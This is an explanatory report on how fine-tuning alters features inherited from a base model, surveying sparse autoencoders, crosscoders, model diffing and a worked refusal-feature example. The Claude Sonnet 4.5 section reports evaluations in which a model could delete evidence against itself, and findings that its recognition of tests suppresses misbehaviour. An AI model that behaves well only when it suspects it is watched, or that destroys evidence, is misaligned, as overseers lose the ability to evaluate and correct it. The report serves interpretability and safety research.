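# How fine-tuning changes the context of features inherited from a pretrained model

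## What a feature is, and what it means for one to gain a new context

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers turn such a network into an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to continue an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, the developers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. When that behaviour is answering users as an assistant, the result is a chat model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The company trained its base model GPT-3 on answers that human labelers had written, then used reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that people rated more highly.

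Researchers can find signals for particular concepts inside these networks, which they call features. One feature becomes active, or "fires", on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code. A network learns most of its features in pretraining. Fine-tuning might add new ones. It might also leave an old feature in place and change where it fires, what fires with it, or what effect it has. For example, if a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, fine-tuning may have produced a new concept of forbidden requests, or it may have connected an old concept, that of somebody declining, to a new trigger. The model could behave exactly the same way in either case.

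### From a conversation to a vector

A chat model, like a base model, only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses. A conversation therefore has to become one string before the model can process it, and a chat template is the rule for writing that string. In the ChatML format, which PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* sets out, each message consists of a special token, the name of a role (system, user or assistant), the text, and another special token. To get an answer, the software writes the opening of an assistant message and the model continues from there. Ordinary web text contains hardly any of these markers, so a feature inherited from pretraining can be active on tokens that almost never appeared in pretraining.

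Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers) and then update that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work relies on. Each layer applies a linear map to the current vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The network has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP layers work on each token separately. A final linear map converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

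Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates of the residual stream vector therefore have no special status, so researchers look for concepts in directions instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states the two hypotheses behind this approach. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations (here, the residual stream at one layer and one token). The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

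### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Some directions are easy to compute. The refusal direction, for instance, is just the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. To find features nobody has thought of in advance, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds an activation $x$ out of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. The version that Templeton and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder:

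$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with the latent's encoder vector $e_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and sets the result to zero if it is negative (that is all ReLU does). What remains is the latent's activation $f_i(x)$. The decoder multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder vector $d_i$ and adds everything up, together with a constant $c$, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

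$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty. Every active latent adds to it, so training favors reconstructions that use few latents. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer.

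A popular alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs for each token and sets all others to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), TopK gave a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU when both had 32,768 latents.

In both designs, the encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it writes into the reconstruction. Because these are separate parameters, we can study a feature's triggers and its direction separately. The encoder is a tool for measuring the language model, not part of it. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a base model and then applies it, unchanged, to the chat model. If a latent fires in the chat model but not in the base model on the same text, then $x$ must differ, because the encoder weights are the same. The natural reading is that some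 earlier layer of the chat model now writes that direction at that token. But directions in superposition overlap slightly, so a change in some other feature can also push $e_i \cdot x$ above zero when the concept itself is absent.

A latent is an attempt to capture a feature, and it can fail. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Dictionary size also affects what counts as one feature. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

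### The context of a feature

The context of a feature is the set of inputs and token positions on which it is active, together with the features active alongside it. In symbols, the positions for latent $i$ in model $M$ are

$$C_M(i) = \{(p,t) : f_i(x^{M}_{p,t}) > \theta\},$$

where $p$ is a text, $t$ a position in it, and $\theta$ a threshold. A feature gains a new context through fine-tuning if $C_{\text{chat}}(i)$ contains positions that $C_{\text{base}}(i)$ lacks, or if other features surround it at positions the two sets share. The comparison only works if both models process the same texts.

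A threshold of zero is probably too low for counting a latent as active. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's supposed meaning, and the match was worse when activation was weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers do not regard very weak activations as especially meaningful, so weak activity alone is poor evidence that a feature has gained a new context.

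Co-activation can mean either that two features are active on the same token within one model, or that one feature is active on the same token in both models.

### Four ways an inherited feature can change

Suppose a base model has a feature for "an assistant declines a request". It fires on phrases like "I'm afraid we can't do that" in customer-service transcripts and novels with butlers, and it makes apologies and excuses more likely to come next. Fine-tuning could change this feature in four ways.

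*It fires on new inputs.* In the pretrained model the feature fired during refusals, but in the chat model it is already active on the last word of a user's request for help with a burglary, before the reply begins. Its direction and effect are unchanged. Researchers can detect this change by running both models on the same requests and comparing activations. A change in when or how strongly an existing feature fires is also called feature drift.

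*It fires alongside new features.* The feature fires on the same apologetic phrases as before, but the other features active on those tokens have changed. In the base model they were features for call centres and formal politeness, and in the chat model there is a feature for weapons. Later layers receive the sum of everything in the residual stream, so a combination of features can have effects that neither has alone. A feature that moves to new inputs will nearly always fire alongside new features there, but the other features can also change while the inputs stay the same.

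*Its direction rotates.* The feature fires on the same tokens with the same strength, but the vector it contributes points in a different direction. Measuring the rotation requires a decoder vector for the feature in each model, which a crosscoder (a dictionary trained on two models at once) provides. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if there is no rotation and 0 if they are at right angles. A low cosine does not prove that the feature's role has changed. An argument by Elhage and colleagues implies that the output is unaffected if the later layers that read the direction have rotated with it.

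*Later layers use the feature differently.* The feature has the same triggers, the same direction, and the same other features active alongside it. But later layers that turned its signal into "sorry" in the base model turn it into an offer of a safer alternative in the chat model. Because the changed weights are in those later layers, comparing activations at the feature's own layer can't reveal the change. Detecting it requires intervening on the feature in each model and comparing the outputs.

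A feature is wholly new, rather than inherited and used in a new context, if no direction in the base model tracks its concept on any input. For example, fine-tuning might create a direction for "this request breaks the developer's rules" where the base model had none. A researcher can show that a given dictionary contains no base-model counterpart, but the base model may still have one, because dictionaries miss many features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary.

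Whether two features count as the same also depends on the definition chosen. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two criteria in discussing how features persist across layers. One treats features as the same if they share a direction, the other if they fire on the same data. Both can also be applied to a pair of models. Matching features by direction makes new triggers easy to see, but a feature that rotates looks like one feature lost and another gained. Rotation is easy to see when features are matched by the data they fire on, but this criterion can split a feature that acquires many new triggers into two. If a feature's triggers, direction and effects all change at once, there may be no good answer to whether it is the old feature or a new one.

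### Steering, ablation and attribution

Researchers can't tell from the texts on which a feature fires whether the feature affects what the model does, so they edit the activation while the model runs.

Steering either adds a direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, or holds a latent at a fixed value. Templeton and colleagues held a latent that fires on errors in code at fixed values in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they gave the model a correct program and held the latent at three times its maximum natural value, it produced an error message for a bug that was not there. With a buggy program and a large negative value, it produced the output the program would have given without the bug. This is good evidence that the direction can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the model ordinarily does, because these values lie outside the normal range.

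Zero ablation removes a feature's direction by replacing $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\, d_i$, while mean ablation sets the feature to its average level. If a chat model stops refusing once a researcher ablates the refusal feature, the feature mattered on that input. The feature may be irrelevant if the model keeps refusing, but other features may also carry the same information.

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every latent tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, work at OpenAI with a dictionary of about two million latents, where that is out of the question. Attribution estimates the result from a gradient. Let $m(x)$ be the output of interest, say the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". For a small edit $\Delta$, calculus gives $m(x+\Delta) \approx m(x) + \Delta \cdot \nabla m(x)$. Zero ablation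 is the edit $\Delta = -f_i(x)\, d_i$, so removing the latent should lower $m$ by about

$$A_i = f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\bigr).$$

A latent's attribution is its activation times the gradient of the output along its decoder vector. If the declining feature is active at strength 3, and each unit along its direction raises $m$ by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. One backward pass gives this gradient for every latent.

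The formula also helps distinguish the four changes. If a feature's attribution to refusal rises after fine-tuning, the rise may come from $f_i(x)$, meaning that the feature fires where it did not before or fires more strongly. It may also come from $d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)$, which depends on the feature's direction, on how later layers respond to that direction, and, because those layers are nonlinear, on what else is active. The product alone does not show which of these changed.

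Attribution approximates the effects of ablation fairly well. In the case studies by Templeton and colleagues, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects. It fails when the gradient changes a lot over the distance of the edit. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a curve that has levelled off, where the local slope is near zero even though a large step back would matter. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the estimates were generally good but sometimes too low. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the whole distance of the edit, improved them considerably.

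A feature's activity is a much worse guide to its influence than the gradient is. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablated single latents in four model–SAE pairs. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases, while a prediction based on how the latent's activity varied with the output across ordinary prompts was right in 17–35%. They also prove that this failure is not due to statistical chance alone. Ordinary text produces only some combinations of activations, and an intervention usually moves the model outside them, so two models can agree on everything observed and still respond in opposite ways to the intervention.

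Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning often start by ranking latents by how much their activity changed. This ranking is a reasonable way to find features with new contexts, but it does not show which of them cause the new behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They compared the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between bad and good answers with the 100 whose activity differed most from that of a well-behaved model. The first group included more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour.

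### Why researchers expected reuse

Researchers expected fine-tuning to mostly reuse existing capabilities even before these comparisons, partly because it took so little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put the compute for instruction fine-tuning at about 0.1% of that for pretraining. Studies of mechanisms then supported this expectation. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took small models that could count one letter and fine-tuned them to count another, using data in which the second count was always or often one higher. When pretraining had hardly covered the second letter, the models learned a thin "wrapper" over the old skill, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old behaviour. When pretraining had covered the letter well, fine-tuning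 amplified the existing ability. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. A circuit of 72 attention heads matched the base model's full accuracy, and the same heads recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions. But in the two versions tuned on arithmetic, whose accuracy had risen from 66% to 82%, the full circuit had grown to 175 heads, so fine-tuning had added to the circuit as well as reusing it. The argument from compute has also weakened since then. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI put more of its effort for GPT-5 into scaling post-training, the stage after pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*,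 wrote that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities "remains elusive".

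## Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model: the first crosscoder comparison

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic produced a list of differences between Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Researchers call such a list a model diff. It is meant to let them study what changed without going through the whole model, much as a programmer reviews a software update by reading only the changed lines. The team presented its results as very preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

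A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to work out which latents correspond. They would have to do this if they trained a separate SAE on each model, and the two dictionaries may divide the same concepts differently because SAE training is partly random.

### One activation, two decoder vectors

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record two residual stream vectors at each token, $x^B$ from the base model and $x^C$ from the chat model. Each latent has one encoder vector per model, but only a single activation, which depends on both:

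$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^B \cdot x^B + e_i^C \cdot x^C + b_i)$$

That activation then multiplies a separate decoder vector for each model:

$$\hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B, \qquad \hat{x}^C = c^C + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^C$$

With only one activation, a latent can't be on in one model and off in the other at the same token. What it writes can differ, though. Its two decoder vectors can have different directions and different lengths, and either of them can shrink to nothing. Training minimises

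$$\lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lVert x^C - \hat{x}^C \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert \right).$$

Apart from the last bracket, this is an ordinary SAE applied to the two vectors concatenated. An ordinary SAE would penalize the length of the concatenated decoder vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^B \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^C \rVert^2}$. The crosscoder instead penalizes the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, which is why it finds latents that belong to only one model.

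Suppose a latent stands for a concept that only the base model has, and its base decoder vector has length 1. A chat decoder vector of length 0.1 might reduce the error slightly by fitting some other feature that is active on the same tokens. Adding this vector raises the square-root penalty from 1 to about 1.005, so even a tiny reduction in error can offset the increase. It raises the sum penalty from 1 to 1.1. If the reduction in error doesn't offset this larger increase, the vector shrinks to zero and the latent belongs to the base model alone.

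The square root also favours merging latents. If two latents, one for each model, are active on the same tokens and have decoder vectors of length 1, their total penalty is 2 under either rule. Merging them into a single latent leaves the penalty at 2 under the sum but lowers it to 1.41 under the square root. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that penalising the joint length produces no model-specific latents in practice.

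After training, the researchers sort the latents by relative norm, the chat model's share of the total decoder length:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^C \rVert}{\lVert d_i^B \rVert + \lVert d_i^C \rVert}$$

A relative norm near 0 marks a base-only latent, one near 1 a chat-only latent, and one around 0.5 a shared latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put the cut-offs for model-specific latents at 0.05 and 0.95, so a model-specific latent has one decoder vector more than 19 times as long as the other. The relative norm measures how strongly a latent writes to each model, not how often the underlying feature is active in each.

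### What differed in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of the two models. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it, together about 1% of the dictionary, and the great majority of the rest were shared.

For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and has the same function in both models. But for a few thousand latents, the cosine between the vectors was very low or negative. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that in these cases the chat model uses a concept from the base model in a new way.

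That guess is reasonable, but a rotation alone is weak evidence of a new role. These latents have the same activation in both models, so the crosscoder has found a change in their direction, not new triggers. Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders across the layers of a single model, and found that a typical feature's direction drifted substantially from layer to layer even where the feature remained strong. To them, MLP layers seemed to relay many features unchanged except for their direction. If that can happen within one model, a rotation between two models may not mean much either.

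Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two imaginary models and rotated some of the features that the models shared. Larger rotations gave lower cosines, and they regard this as support for reading low-cosine latents as "same features, used differently". The result shows that the crosscoder can detect a rotation, but it doesn't show that the features are used differently, because artificial activations have no later layers that could use them. In real models, they found that low-cosine latents often fired in quite specific contexts and tended to fire on a single token.

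Some of the base-only latents fired on conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with the way Claude learns to converse. One fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI assistant is best understood as a character that the base model could already portray, and they cite the reuse of pretrained features as evidence. They caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than features that fine-tuning creates, in which case researchers will mostly find reuse because that is what they can recognise. The few thousand uninterpretable chat-only latents are roughly what we would expect if this is true.

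Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. A shared latent is penalized for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two reconstructions, so if it is worth having, its net benefit is twice that of a comparable latent for one model. When the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, training fills it with shared latents first, and model-specific latents are learned only if they fire often, for instance by covering several unrelated concepts. In their comparison of two smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. In artificial data, this difference appeared only when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features. This explanation seems better to me than the one about hard-to-read new features, at least for model-specific latents as a whole, because it also covers the base-only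 latents, which fine-tuning cannot have created.

### A replication on Gemma 2 2B

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the comparison within days on Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose base and chat weights Google has published. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half general text and half chat logs. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

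Kissane and colleagues reproduced the main results. The latents fell into the same three groups, and most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few exceptions where the cosine was very low or negative. But they found about 225 chat-only latents and only about 60 base-only ones, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly equal numbers. Base-only latents made up 0.4% of the dictionary, about the same share as in Claude 3 Sonnet, and chat-only latents made up 1.4%, about three times the share. These percentages are only loosely comparable, because the dictionary was some sixty times smaller. The researchers don't know whether the asymmetry between chat-only and base-only counts comes from Gemma or from their training setup.

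Their text format may have hidden some differences. Gemma's official chat template often breaks the base model, so they marked conversation turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" in both models. This kept the tokens identical, which the method requires. But if a chat feature fires mainly on the template's special tokens, as the researchers suspect some do, this crosscoder could not have learned it.

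The researchers looked at only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting. One base-only latent seemed to fire when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, while a chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer starts. The base-only latent and Claude's smartphone-assistant latent led them to wonder whether fine-tuning has to "delete" outdated representations of conversations with an assistant and replace them.

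A latent could also come out base-only because fine-tuning made its feature active on every token, as a reader's comment below the post points out. The constant $c^C$ would then absorb the feature and the latent would need no chat decoder vector, so a feature that was always on would look like one that had vanished. This is an extreme case, since the feature would have to be active on ordinary web text too. Marks and colleagues also note, from the earlier SAE work on Claude 3 Sonnet, that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are commonly active in Claude's own conversations with users. This is more telling, because it means the chat model still has concepts very close to "smartphone assistant" and applies them to itself. In Gemma, the base-only and chat-only latents fire within a few tokens of each other, which might also happen if fine-tuning had moved a single feature slightly earlier.

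### Running one model's SAE on another

Lindsey and colleagues mention another way to compare models, which is better suited to features whose context has changed. It runs a base model's SAE on both models and looks for latents that are active in only one. They think this would show how the chat model uses existing concepts in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of concepts specific to one model.

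Suppose the feature for declining a request starts to activate in a new context in the chat model. The base-model SAE computes a separate activation for each model on the same token, perhaps 0 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. A crosscoder computes only one activation for both models, so if its shared latent for declining is active, it also adds the direction to the base model's reconstruction, where it doesn't belong.

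An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning creates, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error or activates latents for other things. This is presumably why Lindsey and colleagues expect crosscoders to work better when fine-tuning uses a larger fraction of the compute. They had not compared the two methods, though they cite earlier evidence that SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version.

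### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an SAE to examine how the model had changed during post-training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), it trained the SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, and ranked features by how much their average activation had changed on several sets of prompts. The comparison covers only part of the changes between the base model and the assistant, because it started from a snapshot that had already had some post-training.

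Almost nothing changed on documents like those used in pretraining. Ordinary chat questions produced large changes, but mostly in features for conversation format, such as the colon after "Human". On four sets of tests that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence against itself, a feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two sets and ranked third and fifth on the others. Features for machine-generated text, for fictional content, and for AI safety and the rationalist movement also rose into the top ten on some sets. Anthropic concludes that the model may have been able to recognise artificial scenarios from near the start of post-training, and that this recognition became more prominent.

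On a set of synthetic scenarios, the feature with the second-largest rise was labelled "AI refusal and cautious response language". This is close to the example of a refusal feature that fires on the user's request. For this set, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own refusals can't explain the rise. A feature for harmful how-to requests ranked fifth. These results are suggestive, but an automated system wrote both labels, and a higher average could mean that a feature fires on new tokens or that it fires more strongly on the old ones. The scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training.

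Unlike the 2024 comparison, this one included a causal test. The researchers picked fourteen directions related to the model's awareness that it is in a test: the four features for fake, fictional, machine-generated and AI-safety content, six other SAE features, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered the model against each direction on 100 of the synthetic scenarios. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it was probably in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the fourteen directions made these remarks significantly rarer, and steering against some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength had smaller effects on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour. Features that became more active during post-training therefore affect what the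 model says about its situation, and at least some of the fourteen directions also affect how it behaves.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared the final Sonnet 4.5 with its actual base model, though with a different tool. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then measured how closely each model's activations matched these vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins.

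The base model and the final model had similar profiles of emotions, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training raised vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered ones such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user asked how the model felt about the possibility that Anthropic might stop serving it, "brooding" became strongly active only after post-training. But the changes on neutral and difficult prompts had a correlation of 0.90, so post-training mostly shifted the emotions in the same way whatever the prompt, though somewhat more on difficult ones. This is feature drift, but it looks more like a change in the general level of each emotion than a set of new triggers.

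Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both models and assumed that the vectors keep their meaning, so they could not measure rotation. A large rotation is unlikely, because it would have scrambled the base model's profile, and the correlation was 0.83. The lower correlation on difficult prompts is harder to interpret, because a real change in which emotions are active and a slight mismatch between the vectors and the base model would both reduce it.

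## A refusal feature with extra triggers: how one changed feature can look like two

In the crosscoder comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, each model had between four and five thousand latents that the other lacked. If chat-only latents represent what fine-tuning added and base-only latents represent what it removed, there is no obvious reason for the two counts to be so close, and most people would expect more additions than removals.

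Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found the same pattern in other pairs of models at Anthropic. The two models in a pair had nearly the same number of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones were similar across the two models. When the researchers compared a base model with an assistant, the base-only and chat-only latents fired on similar examples of chatbot behaviour. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) also note in *SAE on activation differences* that the latents exclusive to one model are often qualitatively similar to those exclusive to the other.

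A base-only latent and a chat-only latent may represent the same feature, changed by fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving refusals. A base model might have a feature for the Assistant refusing a request. In the fine-tuned model, a similar feature might also carry "refusal context from the Human prompt", or it might co-activate strongly with a relevant context feature in the same model. The example combines two kinds of change, new inputs to a feature and new features active alongside it.

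### What a crosscoder pays for extra triggers

A crosscoder has trouble with extra triggers because each latent has a single activation shared by both models. The following example is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose both models represent refusal by the same direction, of length 1, and the feature always fires at strength 1. In the base model it fires on 10 tokens, all inside refusals. In the chat model it fires on those 10 tokens and on 20 more in users' harmful requests. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the loss is the squared error plus the penalty, summed over all tokens.

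| Latents used | Error | Penalty | Total cost | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent on all 30 tokens | 20 | 6 | 26 | 30 |
| A shared latent on 10 tokens, a chat-only latent on the other 20 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| A base-only latent on 10 tokens, a chat-only latent on all 30 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The single shared latent has a high loss because it adds "refusal" to the base model's reconstruction on 20 tokens where the base model has no such signal, with an error of 1 on each. Training could reduce this error by shortening the latent's base decoder vector. At the best length, about 0.28, the loss falls to 10.6, still far more than 4.

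The other two solutions reconstruct both models perfectly and have the same penalty. The penalty adds 0.1 each time a latent writes the refusal direction into one model on one token. Perfect reconstruction requires that direction on 10 tokens in the base model and 30 in the chat model, so the total is 40 times 0.1, or 4, however the latents divide those tokens. Minder and colleagues describe the same tie in general terms, and they measured the resulting artefact, which they call Latent Decoupling, in Gemma 2 2B.

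If training produces the base-only and chat-only pair, the model diff will make it look as if fine-tuning removed one feature and added another, although it removed nothing. Such pairs would also explain both parts of the puzzle. Each feature split this way adds exactly one latent to each model's list, and the two latents fire on related text because they represent the same concept.

Counting activations does separate the two solutions, because the pair has two latents active on each of the 10 shared tokens. A crosscoder that limits how many latents may be active, instead of penalising how strongly they fire, therefore favours the shared latent with a chat-only supplement. This removes the phantom base-only latent, but the chat-only latent remains and looks like a new feature even though it has the same direction as the shared latent. Minder and colleagues describe it as a significant limitation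 of their work that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a latent that fine-tuning created from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

Now suppose the base model's feature also has triggers that the chat model has lost, and fires on 5 further tokens, perhaps in apologies that the chat model no longer treats as refusals. The description with a shared latent now takes three latents: a shared one on 10 tokens, a chat-only one on 20 and a base-only one on 5. The pair still takes only two, a base-only latent on 15 tokens and a chat-only latent on 30. Both solutions have a penalty of 4.5, so a crosscoder that is short of latents should learn the pair.

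The pair is also easier to compute. Its base-only latent can depend only on the base model's activation, and its chat-only latent only on the chat model's. The shared latent in the tidy solution has to be active when both models have the feature and stay at zero when only one does. An encoder that takes one weighted sum and sets negative values to zero can't do this exactly if the feature's strength varies. For the latent to return the right strength when both models have the feature, the two weights must add up to 1 and the bias must be zero. But for it to stay at zero when only one model has the feature, neither weight can be positive, so the weights can't add up to 1.

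So a feature that loses some triggers and gains others is a better candidate for splitting than one that only gains them. The refusal feature in the illustration only gains triggers, and the crosscoder does equally well by splitting it or keeping it whole.

### What the artificial data reproduced

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause of the symmetry in their artificial activations, which they built by summing known factors that stand in for true features. In the basic version, each factor was either shared by the models or exclusive to one.

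They trained crosscoders on this data in two conditions. The ample-space condition had 4,096 latents for 450 factors (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), while the scarce-space condition had 1,024 latents for 700 factors (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model). In real models, exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones, and the crosscoders reproduced this pattern only when space was scarce.

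The basic version also reproduced the three clusters of relative norms, but not the symmetry. When the researchers gave one model more exclusive factors than the other, the crosscoder found correspondingly more exclusive latents for that model. A crosscoder therefore does not automatically produce equal numbers, and the replication on Gemma 2 2B also found uneven counts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that the symmetry probably comes from something particular to their models or training setup, such as the composition of the dataset.

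They then changed the artificial data to imitate the refusal example. Both models now had all the same factors, but the factors differed in their co-activation probability. A factor with probability 1 was always active in both models together, and one with probability 0 was active in each model independently of the other. The crosscoder represented factors with a low probability as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. A reader who took this output at face value would have wrongly concluded that each model had concepts the other lacked.

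In the refusal example, the benefit of splitting a shared latent depends heavily on how much the active tokens overlap between the two models. If a factor is active on 10 tokens in each model and the two sets have no token in common, a shared latent that covers them all gives a loss of 24, while a base-only and a chat-only latent together give a loss of 2. If 9 of the 10 tokens coincide, the shared latent gives a loss of only 4.2. Splitting it then reduces the loss by just 2.2, and a crosscoder with a limited number of latents can probably use the extra one better elsewhere.

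Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this version a crude mock-up, and it differs from the refusal example in an important way. The triggers of its rarely co-active factors have moved, so each model has some that the other lacks. The crosscoder has to split these factors because no other solution has an equally low loss. A refusal feature that keeps all its old triggers and gains some in the user's prompt is active in the chat model whenever it is active in the base model. For such a feature, a shared latent with a chat-only supplement has the same loss as a split, and that solution is not symmetric. The mock-up also leaves out the other half of the illustration, in which the refusal feature fires alongside a new context feature within one model.

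### Other explanations for the symmetry

Chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data evidently account for some of the exclusive latents, but they are not the reason the two models have about the same number. Training on too many conversations between a human and an assistant might fill both models' exclusive lists with latents about chatbots, which would be a simpler explanation. To test this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained the crosscoder on pretraining data alone. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two models' numbers stayed about as close as before.

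Chance seems unlikely too, given how consistently the researchers saw the pattern. Fine-tuning might also replace old features one for one, such as by deleting a "smartphone assistant" feature and adding a "Claude" feature. That would produce equal numbers and similar contexts, just as a split feature would, so the counts alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The direction of the latents can help, because the two halves of a split feature should have nearly parallel decoder vectors, one in the base model and one in the chat model, while a replacement could point in any direction.

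Refusal features probably account for only a small part of the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with a base model and a "helpful-only" version of that model, meaning one fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to decline harmful requests. This fine-tuning was comparatively unlikely to give refusal features new triggers. If changed contexts explain the symmetry, many other features must have acquired new triggers, presumably those for instructions, turns of conversation and the assistant's role.

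The account fits Gemma 2 2B poorly. Even if every base-only latent there is half of a split feature, at most about 60 of the 225 chat-only latents have a base-only counterpart. The remaining 165 or so might represent new concepts, or they might supplement shared latents and so lengthen only the chat model's list. The account doesn't explain why Gemma should have so many unpaired latents and the Claude models so few.

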